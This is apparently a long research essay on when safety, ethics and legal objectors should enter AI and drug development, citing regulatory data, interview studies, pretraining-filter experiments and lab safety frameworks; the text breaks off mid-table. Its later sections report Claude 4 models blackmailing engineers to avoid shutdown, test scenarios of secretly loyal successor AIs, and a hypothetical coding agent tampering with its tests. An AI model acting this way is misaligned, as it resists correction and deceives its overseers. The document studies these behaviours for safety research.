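Drug regulation provides data on whether early contact with a reviewer affects the final decision. A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the European Union can ask the European Medicines Agency for scientific advice on how to design its trials, either before or during them. *Challenges and ongoing initiatives towards better integrated EU scientific advice* explains that this advice concerns future plans and does not assess the results in advance. The agency judges the results when the company applies for approval,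 and can block the medicine at that point.

Of the 188 applications that reached an outcome between 2004 and 2007, the agency's committee backed 137, and the other 51 failed or were withdrawn. In 59 of the 188 cases, the company had received advice on at least one of three basic features of its main trials: the outcome to measure, the treatment to compare the drug with, and the statistical methods. Researchers later checked whether these companies had followed the advice.

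Asking for advice made no measurable difference to a company's chances of approval, but following it did. Compared with companies that received no advice, those that followed it had about 15 times the odds of approval, and those that received it but did not follow it had about a sixth of the odds. The counts derived from these ratios are 38 approvals among the 39 applications that followed the advice, 6 among the 20 that did not, and 93 among the 129 without advice. Because only one of the 39 failed, the true ratio for companies that followed the advice could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 111.

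Companies that followed advice differed from the others to begin with, so these figures do not show that following it caused their success. Large companies followed advice in 84% of cases and small ones in 25%. Large companies have more money to enlarge a trial and more experience with regulators, so they would probably have done better anyway. In a presentation on the agency's performance, Aronsson adjusted for company size and the strength of the clinical evidence in 148 of the applications. The odds of success for companies that had followed advice were then 9.6 times those of all the others, with a range from 1.2 to 78. The adjustment cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as how much a company believed in its drug.

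The data also leave out every drug that a company abandoned before applying, whether discouraging advice spared patients a pointless trial or deprived them of a good drug.

The European Medicines Agency (2015) published similar figures for 2008 to 2012. They cover 118 applications and show what the advisers thought of each trial design when the company first submitted it.

| Advisers' view of the original design | What the company did | Applications | Approved |
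|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Kept to the agreed design | 38 | 32 (84%) |
| Unacceptable | Changed it as advised | 50 | 43 (86%) |
| Unacceptable | Did not change it as advised | 29 | 12 (41%) |

In the one remaining case, the company departed from a design that the advisers had accepted, and still won approval.

The advisers criticized two-thirds of the trial designs, and most of the companies affected made changes. Drugs with corrected trial designs then succeeded as often as those with good designs from the start. The comparison is still subject to selection, because a company with a promising drug has more reason to pay for a better trial. The same agency also gave the advice and judged the results, so part of the benefit may come from learning what the agency looks for.

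Of the companies that asked for advice before their main trials began, 78% followed it, compared with 64% of those that asked during the trials. Among companies that followed the advice, approval rates were similar, at 84% for those that asked early and 89% for those that asked late. This fits the idea that late advice is just as sound but harder to act on. However, only 28 companies asked late, so the difference in how many followed the advice could be due to chance.

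Selection can also make advice look useless, when those who skip it are the ones who need it least. Garsen, Steenhof and Zwiers (2021), who work for a regulatory consultancy, studied 96 European applications for new cancer drugs in *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs*. Of the 18 companies that never asked for advice, 16 succeeded, about the same share as among those that asked. But all 16 were medium-sized or large, while the other two were small and both failed. Most of the drugs without advice also belonged to a class that regulators already knew.

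An American study deals with selection better. Since 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given some promising drugs for serious diseases a "breakthrough" designation, which brings intensive guidance from senior staff on trial design. In *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026) matched these drugs with similar ones from before the programme and compared the change over time with the change among drugs that did not qualify in either period. The programme shortened clinical development by 23%, with the largest effect for inexperienced companies. The researchers found no increase in reports of harmful effects per patient.

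The FDA did not lower its standard for approval, so early conversation with a reviewer can evidently save time without making the final review less strict. But the designation also lets the FDA review parts of an application before the rest is ready, so guidance may not account for all the time saved. Companies also usually request the designation only after their first or second phase of trials, when they already have evidence that the drug works. The study therefore covers advice given in the middle of development, and provides little evidence about objections to a project that is still only a plan.

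### What a veto would have stopped

None of the early critics in these studies could end a project. They could only argue (the students), ask (Fisher's visitors), or recommend (the drug advisers). The results moderately support giving critics an early voice, but they don't directly test giving them an early veto.

The European figures allow a guess at the effect of a veto. If the advisers could have cancelled any drug whose trial design they judged unacceptable, they would have stopped all 79, including the 43 that succeeded after a redesign and the 12 that succeeded without the requested changes. A power to reject only the design would have done less damage, because companies could have submitted a better one.

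The advisers were not necessarily wrong about the 12 approved drugs, since a drug can work well enough to win approval despite a poor trial. The companies that ignored advice may also have been the ones with the best reasons to. Still, the same agency later approved 41% of the drugs whose companies had rejected its early criticism, and that record is a poor basis for giving early critics the power to cancel projects.

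The companies also had a strong reason to listen, because the agency would eventually decide on their application. An AI company could give its objectors some of that influence. At the first planning meeting, safety researchers could tell the builders which tests the coding agent must pass before staff may use it, and let the builders choose how to pass them.

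## Interviews and surveys on when AI companies involve ethics, risk and legal staff

Such a test would influence the builders only if someone could hold back an agent that failed it. Researchers have tried to find out whether AI companies give their ethics, risk and legal staff that power, mostly by interviewing and surveying those staff.

### A review of 161 studies

Companies call much of this work "responsible AI", a label that covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of it. They searched for studies from 2018 to August 2025 with industry participants, followed up the citations, and read every paper themselves. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops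 in 26, and some studies used more than one method. Only two studies included a controlled experiment.

More than 120 of the papers mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams have too few people and often have to work within product teams' timelines and budgets, which may leave time for only a superficial check. Leaders frequently resist when employees ask for work that would cost money or delay a launch.

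The review also found that end users usually become involved only after the product's core features are final, and often through a go-between such as a user researcher. By then they can report faults but have little say in the basic design. Most fairness toolkits also focus on late stages, testing a model's output and offering little help with choosing data. Deng and colleagues describe leaving all responsible AI work until just before deployment, or later, as one way such work fails.

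Conditions seem to have improved. Earlier studies describe volunteers who discovered bias by chance, and employers who wanted staff to respond to "public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. Studies published since 2023 describe more permanent roles and fixed procedures. Some of these report that teams consider biased data and effects on marginalised groups while they are still defining the problem. Most of the evidence for this trend comes from comparing different people at different companies. One exception is Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that people had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but this does not show that ethics staff were allowed to change products.

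### What staff can tell an interviewer

The figure of more than 120 counts papers that mention the problem, and several of them may describe the same large company, so it does not mean that three-quarters of companies neglect this work. Many of the interviewees work on responsible AI themselves, so they have good reason to notice when it lacks money.

Deng and colleagues list product managers, executives and legal teams among the people whom researchers have rarely studied. A product manager might give a different account, perhaps of an ethics review that delayed a harmless feature for months. Such false alarms therefore hardly appear in this literature, but that is not evidence that they are rare.

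People may also hold back when asked about compliance. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), an interview study that included legal and compliance staff, the researchers first talked informally with most participants to build trust, and stressed that they were not judging anyone's compliance. These precautions probably help, but employees still have reasons to play down a breach.

A detailed interview can show how something happened, including why a reviewer gave in. One credible account is enough to establish that a practice exists, but interviews cannot establish how common the practice is or whether hearing objectors earlier made a product safer.

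The studies also cover some companies much better than others. Of the 161 studies, 130 include participants from the United States and only nine include participants from Asia. Most of the research predates generative AI or does not focus on it, and Deng and colleagues call for studies of frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published research of the kind they were reviewing.

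### Ethics staff without a product

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is one of the most detailed accounts. Between February and July 2023, the researchers interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Most were engineers, researchers, or product and project managers. The researchers did not seek out legal or policy staff.

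These employees did not join projects at a fixed stage. An applied scientist described several close collaborations with product teams, each begun at a different stage and with different access to information. Before one major launch, the scientist was told "You have 3 months before we ship" and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

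Product teams often had no duty to share their plans, so ethics staff relied on personal contacts. They ran workshops, advertised their earlier work and looked for teams that would let them try something. The teams that agreed often had time to spare and a personal interest in fairness, so ethics staff may well have given the least criticism to the products that most needed it.

Some companies later introduced formal release reviews. These were optional at first, and ethics staff had to persuade teams to take part by "banging on virtual doors". The reviews became mandatory only with support from company leaders. In the more developed versions, product teams had to document risks and test results, and named people approved each stage of release. Senior leaders sometimes questioned evidence that looked cherry-picked. Reviewers insisted on essential changes before release but let less urgent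 ones wait.

This review is a gate, but product teams expected it and so had to consider possible harms in advance, much as drug companies have reason to consult the agency that will later judge their application.

Even with such procedures, ethics staff had more control over measuring problems than fixing them. On one generative AI product, they wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team considered this function a selling point and kept it, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere. Participants also said that people inside the company had known before release about some problems that later dominated the news. An earlier warning would not have helped in those cases, because the company had given the repairs a low priority.

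However, the interviewees often admitted that they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions, so their explanations of why a team overruled them are partly guesses.

Late involvement also affected what staff asked for. One participant said that the vast majority of product teams thought about responsible AI at the very end. This person therefore concentrated on fixes a team could still add, and spent less time recommending bigger changes such as collecting new data. A count of the objections staff raised will leave out those they kept to themselves because it was too late.

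### Minimum viable ethics

In software, a "minimum viable product" is a first version with just enough features to release. Ahlawat and colleagues adapt the phrase to describe ethics work that has been reduced to what a company will readily accept. Ethics staff made the most progress when they could present a concern as a legal risk, a product fault or a response to a public scandal.

The legal argument was the most effective. One participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, this "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement". A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a problem fixed if it posed no legal risk in the near future and fixing it would badly hurt the product.

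Some participants complained that legal compliance had displaced other work, such as explaining to users how a system reached its decisions. An engineer wanted to promote better local civic content on a social media platform, but the product team resisted because this small share of content would not affect the team's main targets. Reducing the company's own risk can also cause social harm. One participant gave the example of blocking outputs that contain certain identity terms, which can remove mentions of those groups from what users see.

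For the coding agent, this would give some objectors a great advantage, whether or not their warnings were more accurate. An objector who warns that the agent will tamper with its tests can easily present this as a quality problem, because customers do not want faulty code. An objector could not easily do the same with a warning that the agent will put junior programmers out of work, because replacing them may be both lawful and what the customer is paying for. Judging objections by their cost to the company will reject some false alarms, but also true warnings about people who are neither customers nor able to sue.

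Several participants nevertheless thought that product managers should make the final decision. One was frustrated when teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but accepted that a model also has to be useful and affordable. This position is reasonable for contested moral questions, since ethics staff have no more public mandate than product managers. It is less convincing when the harm falls on outsiders whom neither group represents.

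Ahlawat and colleagues want laws with specific standards and real penalties. Such laws would let staff make a legal argument for more of their concerns, although staff would still struggle to raise harms the law did not cover.

### Safety testers, developers and lawyers

Safety testers describe similar problems with timing. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or worked closely with "red teaming", which means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it can do harm. This testing often took place after development and just before public release, so the results were hard to use in the early design. One contractor recalled that furious leaders ordered the team to stop its attacks, and thought the leaders wanted the defenders to win. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience of red teaming, so they may have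 seen few projects from start to finish.

Better procedures do not guarantee that developers will listen. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation with a well-structured governance process, where specialists coached project teams and explained what they wanted. Staff outside the governance team still largely ignored the assessment templates. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none.

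A small experiment in cooperation had more success. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a workshop at an AI startup where Jarvers was the governance officer. In November 2025, eight members of the development team spent 90 minutes, the most that management would pay for, discussing 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act. The company's products were not in the Act's high-risk categories, but its leaders wanted to prepare for possible obligations.

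One requirement was to log system events automatically. The engineers already wanted these logs to trace faults reported by customers, so a single tool could serve both purposes. They also found that the product already met the requirement to tell users when they were dealing with AI. But they rated formal risk management and technical documentation as a lot of work for little benefit, because these seemed to serve auditors. One participant said afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil".

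The participants were talking to a colleague who had organised the workshop, and nobody knows whether their attitudes will last when they next face a deadline. Their priorities also show a limit of cooperation, because developers value documents that help them build the product, while an outside reviewer may need one that developers would never use. Early discussion is a good way to decide how to meet a requirement, but developers should not decide which requirements matter.

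Studies of lawyers are scarce. For *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), researchers gave lawyers written cases about medical AI tools, then studied their memos and interviewed them to learn what information they needed to assess the risks. A company can get useful legal advice as soon as it can supply that information.

*Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) sorted the content of US privacy job postings into topics. Legal oversight of AI products made up 1.7% of the content, and legal support for data protection in product development and business operations made up 1.3%. Employers may give such work to lawyers they already have, so these figures show only that they seldom advertise for it.

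### The promise of faster delivery

Many advocates of early review tell companies it will save time and money. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) borrows the idea from computer security and recommends a first review before anyone writes new code. Galinkin, who worked at the security company Rapid7, argues that safeguards cost less before launch because nobody has to take the system offline to install them. The argument is sensible, but Galinkin gives no cost data.

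The consultancy Bain tells executives that they usually involve legal and risk staff too late and then ask whether they can launch a finished plan. It says that reviewers who know little about the project respond by asking more questions or playing safe. Bain recommends giving each team a "risk partner" while it is still developing its idea. Its evidence is an unnamed bank that added risk specialists to its product teams and had fewer handoffs and faster delivery. Bain gives no figures for this bank and no comparison with similar teams. It also sells advice on how to organise companies, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

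In *Governance isn't the brake, it's the engine*, an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP, Sondag, a lawyer at the software company Intuit, compares late legal review to a tollbooth at the end of a highway. Sondag argues that it gives product teams an incentive to present "something so close to finished that changes are too costly to demand". Builders could plausibly use entrenchment against objectors in this way. Sondag also reports that a new system cut review time for low-risk cases by 80%.

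But besides bringing lawyers in early, that system builds standard rules into the company's data platform, so engineers can find out automatically whether they may use a dataset and for what purpose. The 80% figure refers to review time in the easiest cases. It doesn't measure how long products took to reach customers, what happened in difficult cases or whether the company prevented any harm. Sondag also leads the work that the article praises.

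The interviews give the claim mixed support. The startup's engineers saved effort where one tool met both a legal requirement and their own needs. But after the same workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for limited time and resources. The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed often wanted higher standards at release than product teams did, which led to disputes over schedules.

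Early review saves time overall only if it prevents more work later than it adds at the start. A company cannot assume that it will, because the software repair data showed that late fixes are not always more expensive. The faster development of "breakthrough" drugs is better evidence than Bain's bank example, but it comes from a different industry. A bank could show that it delivers faster by publishing its average time from idea to launch, including repair time, before and after it added risk specialists.

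If lawyers get into the first meeting by promising to speed up the project, colleagues may treat any objection that slows it down as a failure.

### Influence and independence

Sondag wants legal staff to stop acting as reviewers and become "embedded partners". Bain says one obstacle to change is that some risk staff think their role requires independence and see themselves as protectors rather than advisers. A critic would consider that attitude a safeguard worth keeping.

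Critics fear that objectors will be co-opted, gradually adopting the builders' aims while their presence makes a project look responsible without changing it. Ahlawat and colleagues cite a warning from the legal scholar Waldman, whose research found that companies limited privacy staff's contact with product teams and emphasised procedures and paperwork over results. In Waldman's view, the staff's work ended up serving the data collection they were supposed to restrain.

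The law can make this worse. Edelman found that American employers responded to vague anti-discrimination laws by setting up their own procedures. Courts then began to treat those procedures as evidence of compliance, even where the underlying practices had not changed. Deng and colleagues think something similar may already be happening in responsible AI. If so, a company could point to its early meetings with ethics staff as proof of care, even if it had ignored everything they said.

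The interviews in *Minimum Viable Ethics* contain milder signs of co-option. Some staff narrowed their requests because they expected product teams to refuse larger ones, and some deliberately described moral questions as product performance issues to avoid an argument. Others sincerely believed ethics and product quality were much the same thing. An interviewer can't easily tell whether such a person has given in to pressure or has good reasons. It would help to ask what new fact, if any, persuaded them to drop an earlier objection.

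One drawback of keeping objectors at a distance is that they know less. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, some ethics staff could not test the version of a product that customers would use and had to write their own programs to collect its outputs. Some product teams kept release dates secret, which made it hard to prepare a fix in time. One participant said that when ethics staff are left out, product teams choose superficial fixes "9 times out of 10". Another said that a company introduced a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of new products, and that the list broke some of the company's other systems.

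Insiders can also achieve more than their cautious language suggests. Wong, who studied user experience designers, calls their approach "soft resistance". The designers use business arguments to make small changes that may gradually alter a company's routines. Their colleagues consider them radical, though outsiders may find the approach feeble.

Keeping objectors away from a project does not by itself make them independent. Several of the ethics staff interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* were laid off before or after their interviews, and one said that such teams depended on the "whims of people in power". Bringing in a reviewer only a week before launch does not make them freer to object if the product's manager controls their budget. A company can have objectors work with the builders from the start and still have someone outside the project decide their pay and promotion.

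Some ethics teams agreed on joint performance goals with product teams. Such goals give product teams a reason to cooperate when the aim is to fix a fault, but they give ethics staff a reason not to object when the aim is to meet a launch date.

Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a way to check whether ethics staff still have influence. A company that builds a measure of bias into its testing software can count how often managers approve proposed changes that exceed the bias limit. Unlike an interview, this count does not depend on how ethics staff see their own role.

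## Experiments on when safety measures enter model training

One ethics specialist in those interviews spent less time recommending big changes, such as collecting new data, because product teams asked for advice so late. Researchers have begun to test whether it is too late by then. They train otherwise identical models and vary only whether, or when, they add a safety measure. No customers depend on these models, so entrenchment doesn't affect the results. The results for what a model knows differ from those for how it behaves.

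### Forgetting and never learning

A developer that doesn't want a model to help with biological weapons can train it on unfiltered data and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests, or it can remove the dangerous text before pretraining.

A model that never learned certain facts and a model trained afterward not to use them may give the same answers until somebody trains them further. Post-training mostly changes how a model uses what it has learned, and leaves much of the knowledge in the weights. Jain and colleagues (2023) described the change as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. More training can remove the wrapper, even by accident. If the model never learned the facts, somebody would have to teach them from the beginning. The difference matters most for models with published weights.

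O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which is small by commercial standards. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

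A program first searched each document for listed words such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained too few of these words to need a closer look, and the stricter filter discarded the rest. In the last stage of training, a milder version also ran the flagged documents through a small text classifier, which kept almost half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

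The researchers then asked the models expert-written questions about facts that are fairly harmless but closely related to biological threats. When they scored each answer separately, so that a model could not guess by comparing the options, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, a post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous material, suppressed the knowledge slightly better than filtering did. Filtering, the earlier measure, therefore had no clear advantage as long as nobody altered the models further.

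When the researchers trained the models further, the effect of filtering lasted through as many as 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the dangerous subjects, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood. Circuit breaking also wore off quickly when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same training did not give the filtered models the dangerous knowledge. A customer who adapts a published model to their own work could therefore remove a post-training safeguard without meaning to.

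#### The cost of filtering too much

The filtered models did not lose measurable ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense or reading. The researchers had chosen to remove too much rather than too little, and the classifier judged almost half of what the word list caught in the last stage to be harmless. These false alarms did little damage because plenty of other text was available. However, O'Brien and colleagues warn that losing so many documents may have effects that standard tests miss.

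They also accept that 300 million tokens is not many in absolute terms, although they expect good text on genuinely dangerous subjects to be hard to get. Filtering does not stop a model from using a dangerous document it encounters later. The models also had no training as assistants, and answering factual questions is much easier than helping someone through a laboratory procedure.

Filtering the training text is easier to reverse than training on all of it. If the filter removes too much, the developer can probably teach the model some of the missing material later, or let approved scientists supply it with the relevant documents. Developers have no equally reliable way to remove knowledge the model has already learned.

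Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a newer method that isolates knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses in separate modules of a model. The developer can switch these modules on or off, which might avoid a permanent choice between keeping the knowledge and removing it. But somebody has to propose the method before pretraining starts.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its hacking skills

The Beijing company Moonshot applied a similar idea to a product, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 with plans to publish the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks on which a model improves by trial and error) but kept the material for general coding. Moonshot said it did not want to advance the state of the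 art in hacking with a model that anyone could download.

Moonshot has an in-house test of how well its models exploit real software flaws. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), a version trained without the cuts to hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The share of unsolved tasks thus doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

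One likely reason for the modest effect is that exploiting a software flaw depends heavily on understanding software, which a model learns from ordinary code. Specialised biological facts are easier to remove because they come from a small share of the documents. Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to keep its understanding of software, and it apparently did. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The uncut version's score on the same test would show more precisely how the cuts affected its coding ability.

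The timing probably mattered too. On its Kimi website, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3". K3 had already finished pretraining, so leaving material out of the later training could not remove what K3 had already learned. The case therefore shows what happens when a developer stops teaching a subject partway through training, rather than never teaching it. An objector who had asked for a filter before K3's pretraining might have achieved more, though nobody knows how much.

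The same results are also evidence against relying on early review alone. The two models share their pretraining, so most of the rise from 33.3% to 90.5% must have come from later training. Late stages can therefore create a danger as well as reduce one, and reviewers who stopped after testing K3 would have badly underestimated the model that followed.

### When safety data should enter pretraining

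Filtering is less successful at changing a model's behaviour. Two earlier teams removed toxic and other harmful text before pretraining and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into giving harmful answers. A model may need to have seen some bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or going along with a harmful request.

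In the safety-oriented pretraining that Maini and colleagues proposed in 2025, developers rewrite much of the harmful text instead of deleting it. They turn dangerous passages into explanations of the subject and its risks, and the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant declines to help. In some versions, they also insert a tag into harmful text so that the model learns to predict the tag. When the model later writes an answer, a program can drop drafts that seem likely to lead to the tag.

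In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety material at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until they introduced it, the models trained only on safe text. The table shows which starting point led to the fewest harmful answers.

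| When the researchers tested the model | Ordinary answers | Answers with the tag check |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After standard post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |

The model that never saw the safety material was the least safe straight after pretraining, at least in its ordinary answers. The tag check worked best when the model learned the tag from the beginning, except against prompts optimised to break the model, where starting 20% or 60% of the way through worked better. Sam and colleagues speculate that a model which first learns language and general knowledge may absorb the safety material more deeply.

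Including safety material from the start did not visibly reduce the models' abilities. Average scores on seven ability tests were 37.2% with the early start, 36.7% and 35.6% with the later starts, and 36.1% with no safety material. With ordinary answers, the early-start models were also slightly more willing to help with harmless requests.

Models that started safety training earlier also saw more safety material, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing itself matters. The best time may well differ in a model a thousand times larger.

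Even the 60% schedule requires an early decision. The model trains only on safe text at first, so someone has to separate the harmful text from the safe text before the run begins. If a safety researcher first raised the subject halfway through an ordinary run, the model would already have trained on harmful text for weeks.

### Text about how AI behaves

Models are also trained on a great deal of text about AI, including novels about machines that turn on people and research papers that warn of it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this text affects how a model acts. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on the same general text and varied only the material about AI. One model was trained on unfiltered text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. For the other two, the researchers added millions of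 invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult situations. The systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows the share of cases in which each model chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against its developers' intentions.

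| Pretraining text about AI | Scenarios that the added documents resembled | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing the discussion. All four models then went through the same post-training, but what they had read in pretraining still affected them. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose badly in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

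The good examples also worked when they were added late. In another version, Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of training before post-training, and used about a tenth as many. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action in 15.2% of cases, against 13.2% for the model that had read good examples throughout. It lost less ability, averaging 47% on seven tests, compared with 45% for the model with examples throughout and 49% for the unfiltered model.

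Adding examples late also saves computing time. Each full run took about 20,000 hours on a specialised chip, and a team can try many sets of examples at the end of a run in the computing time of one new run. An objector who missed the planning meeting could still propose adding examples at this stage.

The models were too weak to act as agents, so the experiment measured which of two answers they picked, not what they would do with real access to a computer system. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs and see how much results vary by chance. Their post-training was also simpler than that of leading companies, whose methods might erase more of the difference or reach the same result without special pretraining.

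Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found another opportunity to shape a model's values, between pretraining and post-training. They trained models on documents about a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Two models that then received identical alignment training, which teaches the conduct the developer wants, could end up with different values depending on which statement the documents had described.

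### Changing conduct after pretraining

Evidence from commercial models also suggests that behavior stays adjustable. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause and looked for a way to fix it.

They concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely to blame. Nearly all of it was chat, and none of it showed a model using tools to act on its own. When the model had to do this, it fell back on expectations about AI from its pretraining text, probably including science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved even worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

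Kutasov and colleagues reduced misaligned actions in Claude Sonnet 4 without new pretraining. They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, which lowered the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%.

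A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, did equally well even though the situations were quite different. In another comparison, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, combined with stories about admirable AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

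The less successful training, on dilemmas like those in the test, is just as relevant to objectors who arrive late. It lowered the test score without improving the results of separate audits. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues consider the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

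Suppose reviewers report just before release that the coding agent tampers with its tests. The builders' fastest fix is to train it on many examples of leaving tests alone. The agent may then pass the review but still cut corners elsewhere, for example by deleting error messages, and the reviewers' best check will no longer detect the problem. The reviewers would need to keep some checks hidden from the builders.

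This problem remains despite the success of the advice conversations. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of good behavior are often not enough by themselves, and they had to try many kinds of training data to find some whose effects carried over to new situations. So a developer who changes a model's behavior late cannot assume that the change extends beyond the situations the developer has tested.

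### Which decisions can wait

The experiments support a deadline before pretraining for some properties of a model, but not for its design as a whole.

| Property | When a developer can change it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised dangerous knowledge in a model with public weights | Before pretraining, if the change is to last | Whether results from small models hold for large ones |
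| The same knowledge in a model on the company's own servers | Before pretraining, or later through refusals and filters | How well the later safeguards hold |
| Skills with both good and bad uses, such as finding software flaws | Partly at any stage | How much useful skill disappears too |
| Default conduct as an AI assistant | During pretraining, at its end or in post-training | Whether a late change extends to new situations |

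The first row gives the best technical argument for hearing safety researchers before training begins. The models tested had only about one four-hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3, but the developer risks little by acting on the objection. If the researchers are wrong about the danger, the developer has used less than 1% more computing power and lost some documents that it probably did not need. A lawyer's objection to copyrighted training data is also easiest to act on before the model has been trained on it.

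Objectors have more time to influence a model's conduct. A researcher worried about the coding agent's honesty can ask the developer to add good examples at the end of pretraining or to improve post-training, citing the previous model's behaviour as evidence. Stopping the project at the planning stage over such a fault would usually be premature, since the developer has several later chances to correct it.

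Tests on finished models remain necessary even after careful early decisions, because some questions can't be answered until a model exists. Nobody could have worked out K3.1 Pro's hacking score from a list of its training data, and Kutasov and colleagues learned which examples worked only by training models on them.

Whether a filter is worth having also depends on whether the company will publish the model's weights, which it may not decide until general release. If it plans to keep the model on its own servers, it can rely more on later safeguards. If it has not decided, objectors have good reason to ask for the filter anyway, because a company that skips it and later wants to publish the weights would have to repeat pretraining to get the same protection.

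## When frontier labs schedule safety reviews, and what the law requires

A developer will filter its training data only if somebody raises the question before pretraining starts. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, have published safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities the labs test for, when they test, and how they will respond to the results. These frameworks show the stages at which the labs have scheduled a chance to raise safety objections.

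METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks as of December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for release. Nine set conditions for halting a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and nine said when or how often the company would test. xAI's framework set conditions for halting a release but not for halting development, and it had no testing schedule. An xAI researcher could still have raised doubts about a training run, but the framework set no deadline for anyone to respond.

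Most of the frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which describe things a model can do, such as helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company must add safeguards or stop. Meta promised in its framework to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the danger. Google DeepMind set thresholds for misuse, for AI research and for models that pursue goals of their own. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, extended its pre-release reviews to cover large internal deployments of models that can greatly speed up AI research.

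Thresholds affect the timing of safety reviews because developers can't test a model until it exists. By the time a test shows that a model has reached a threshold, it is too late to filter its pretraining data.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI review at each stage

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

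| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | No fixed review; a designated officer approves "relevant" development decisions | No fixed review; a forecast that the model will reach the Critical level calls for extra safeguards |
| During training | Risk reports every three to six months, not tied to any training run | Security controls from the High level; further safeguards from the Critical level |
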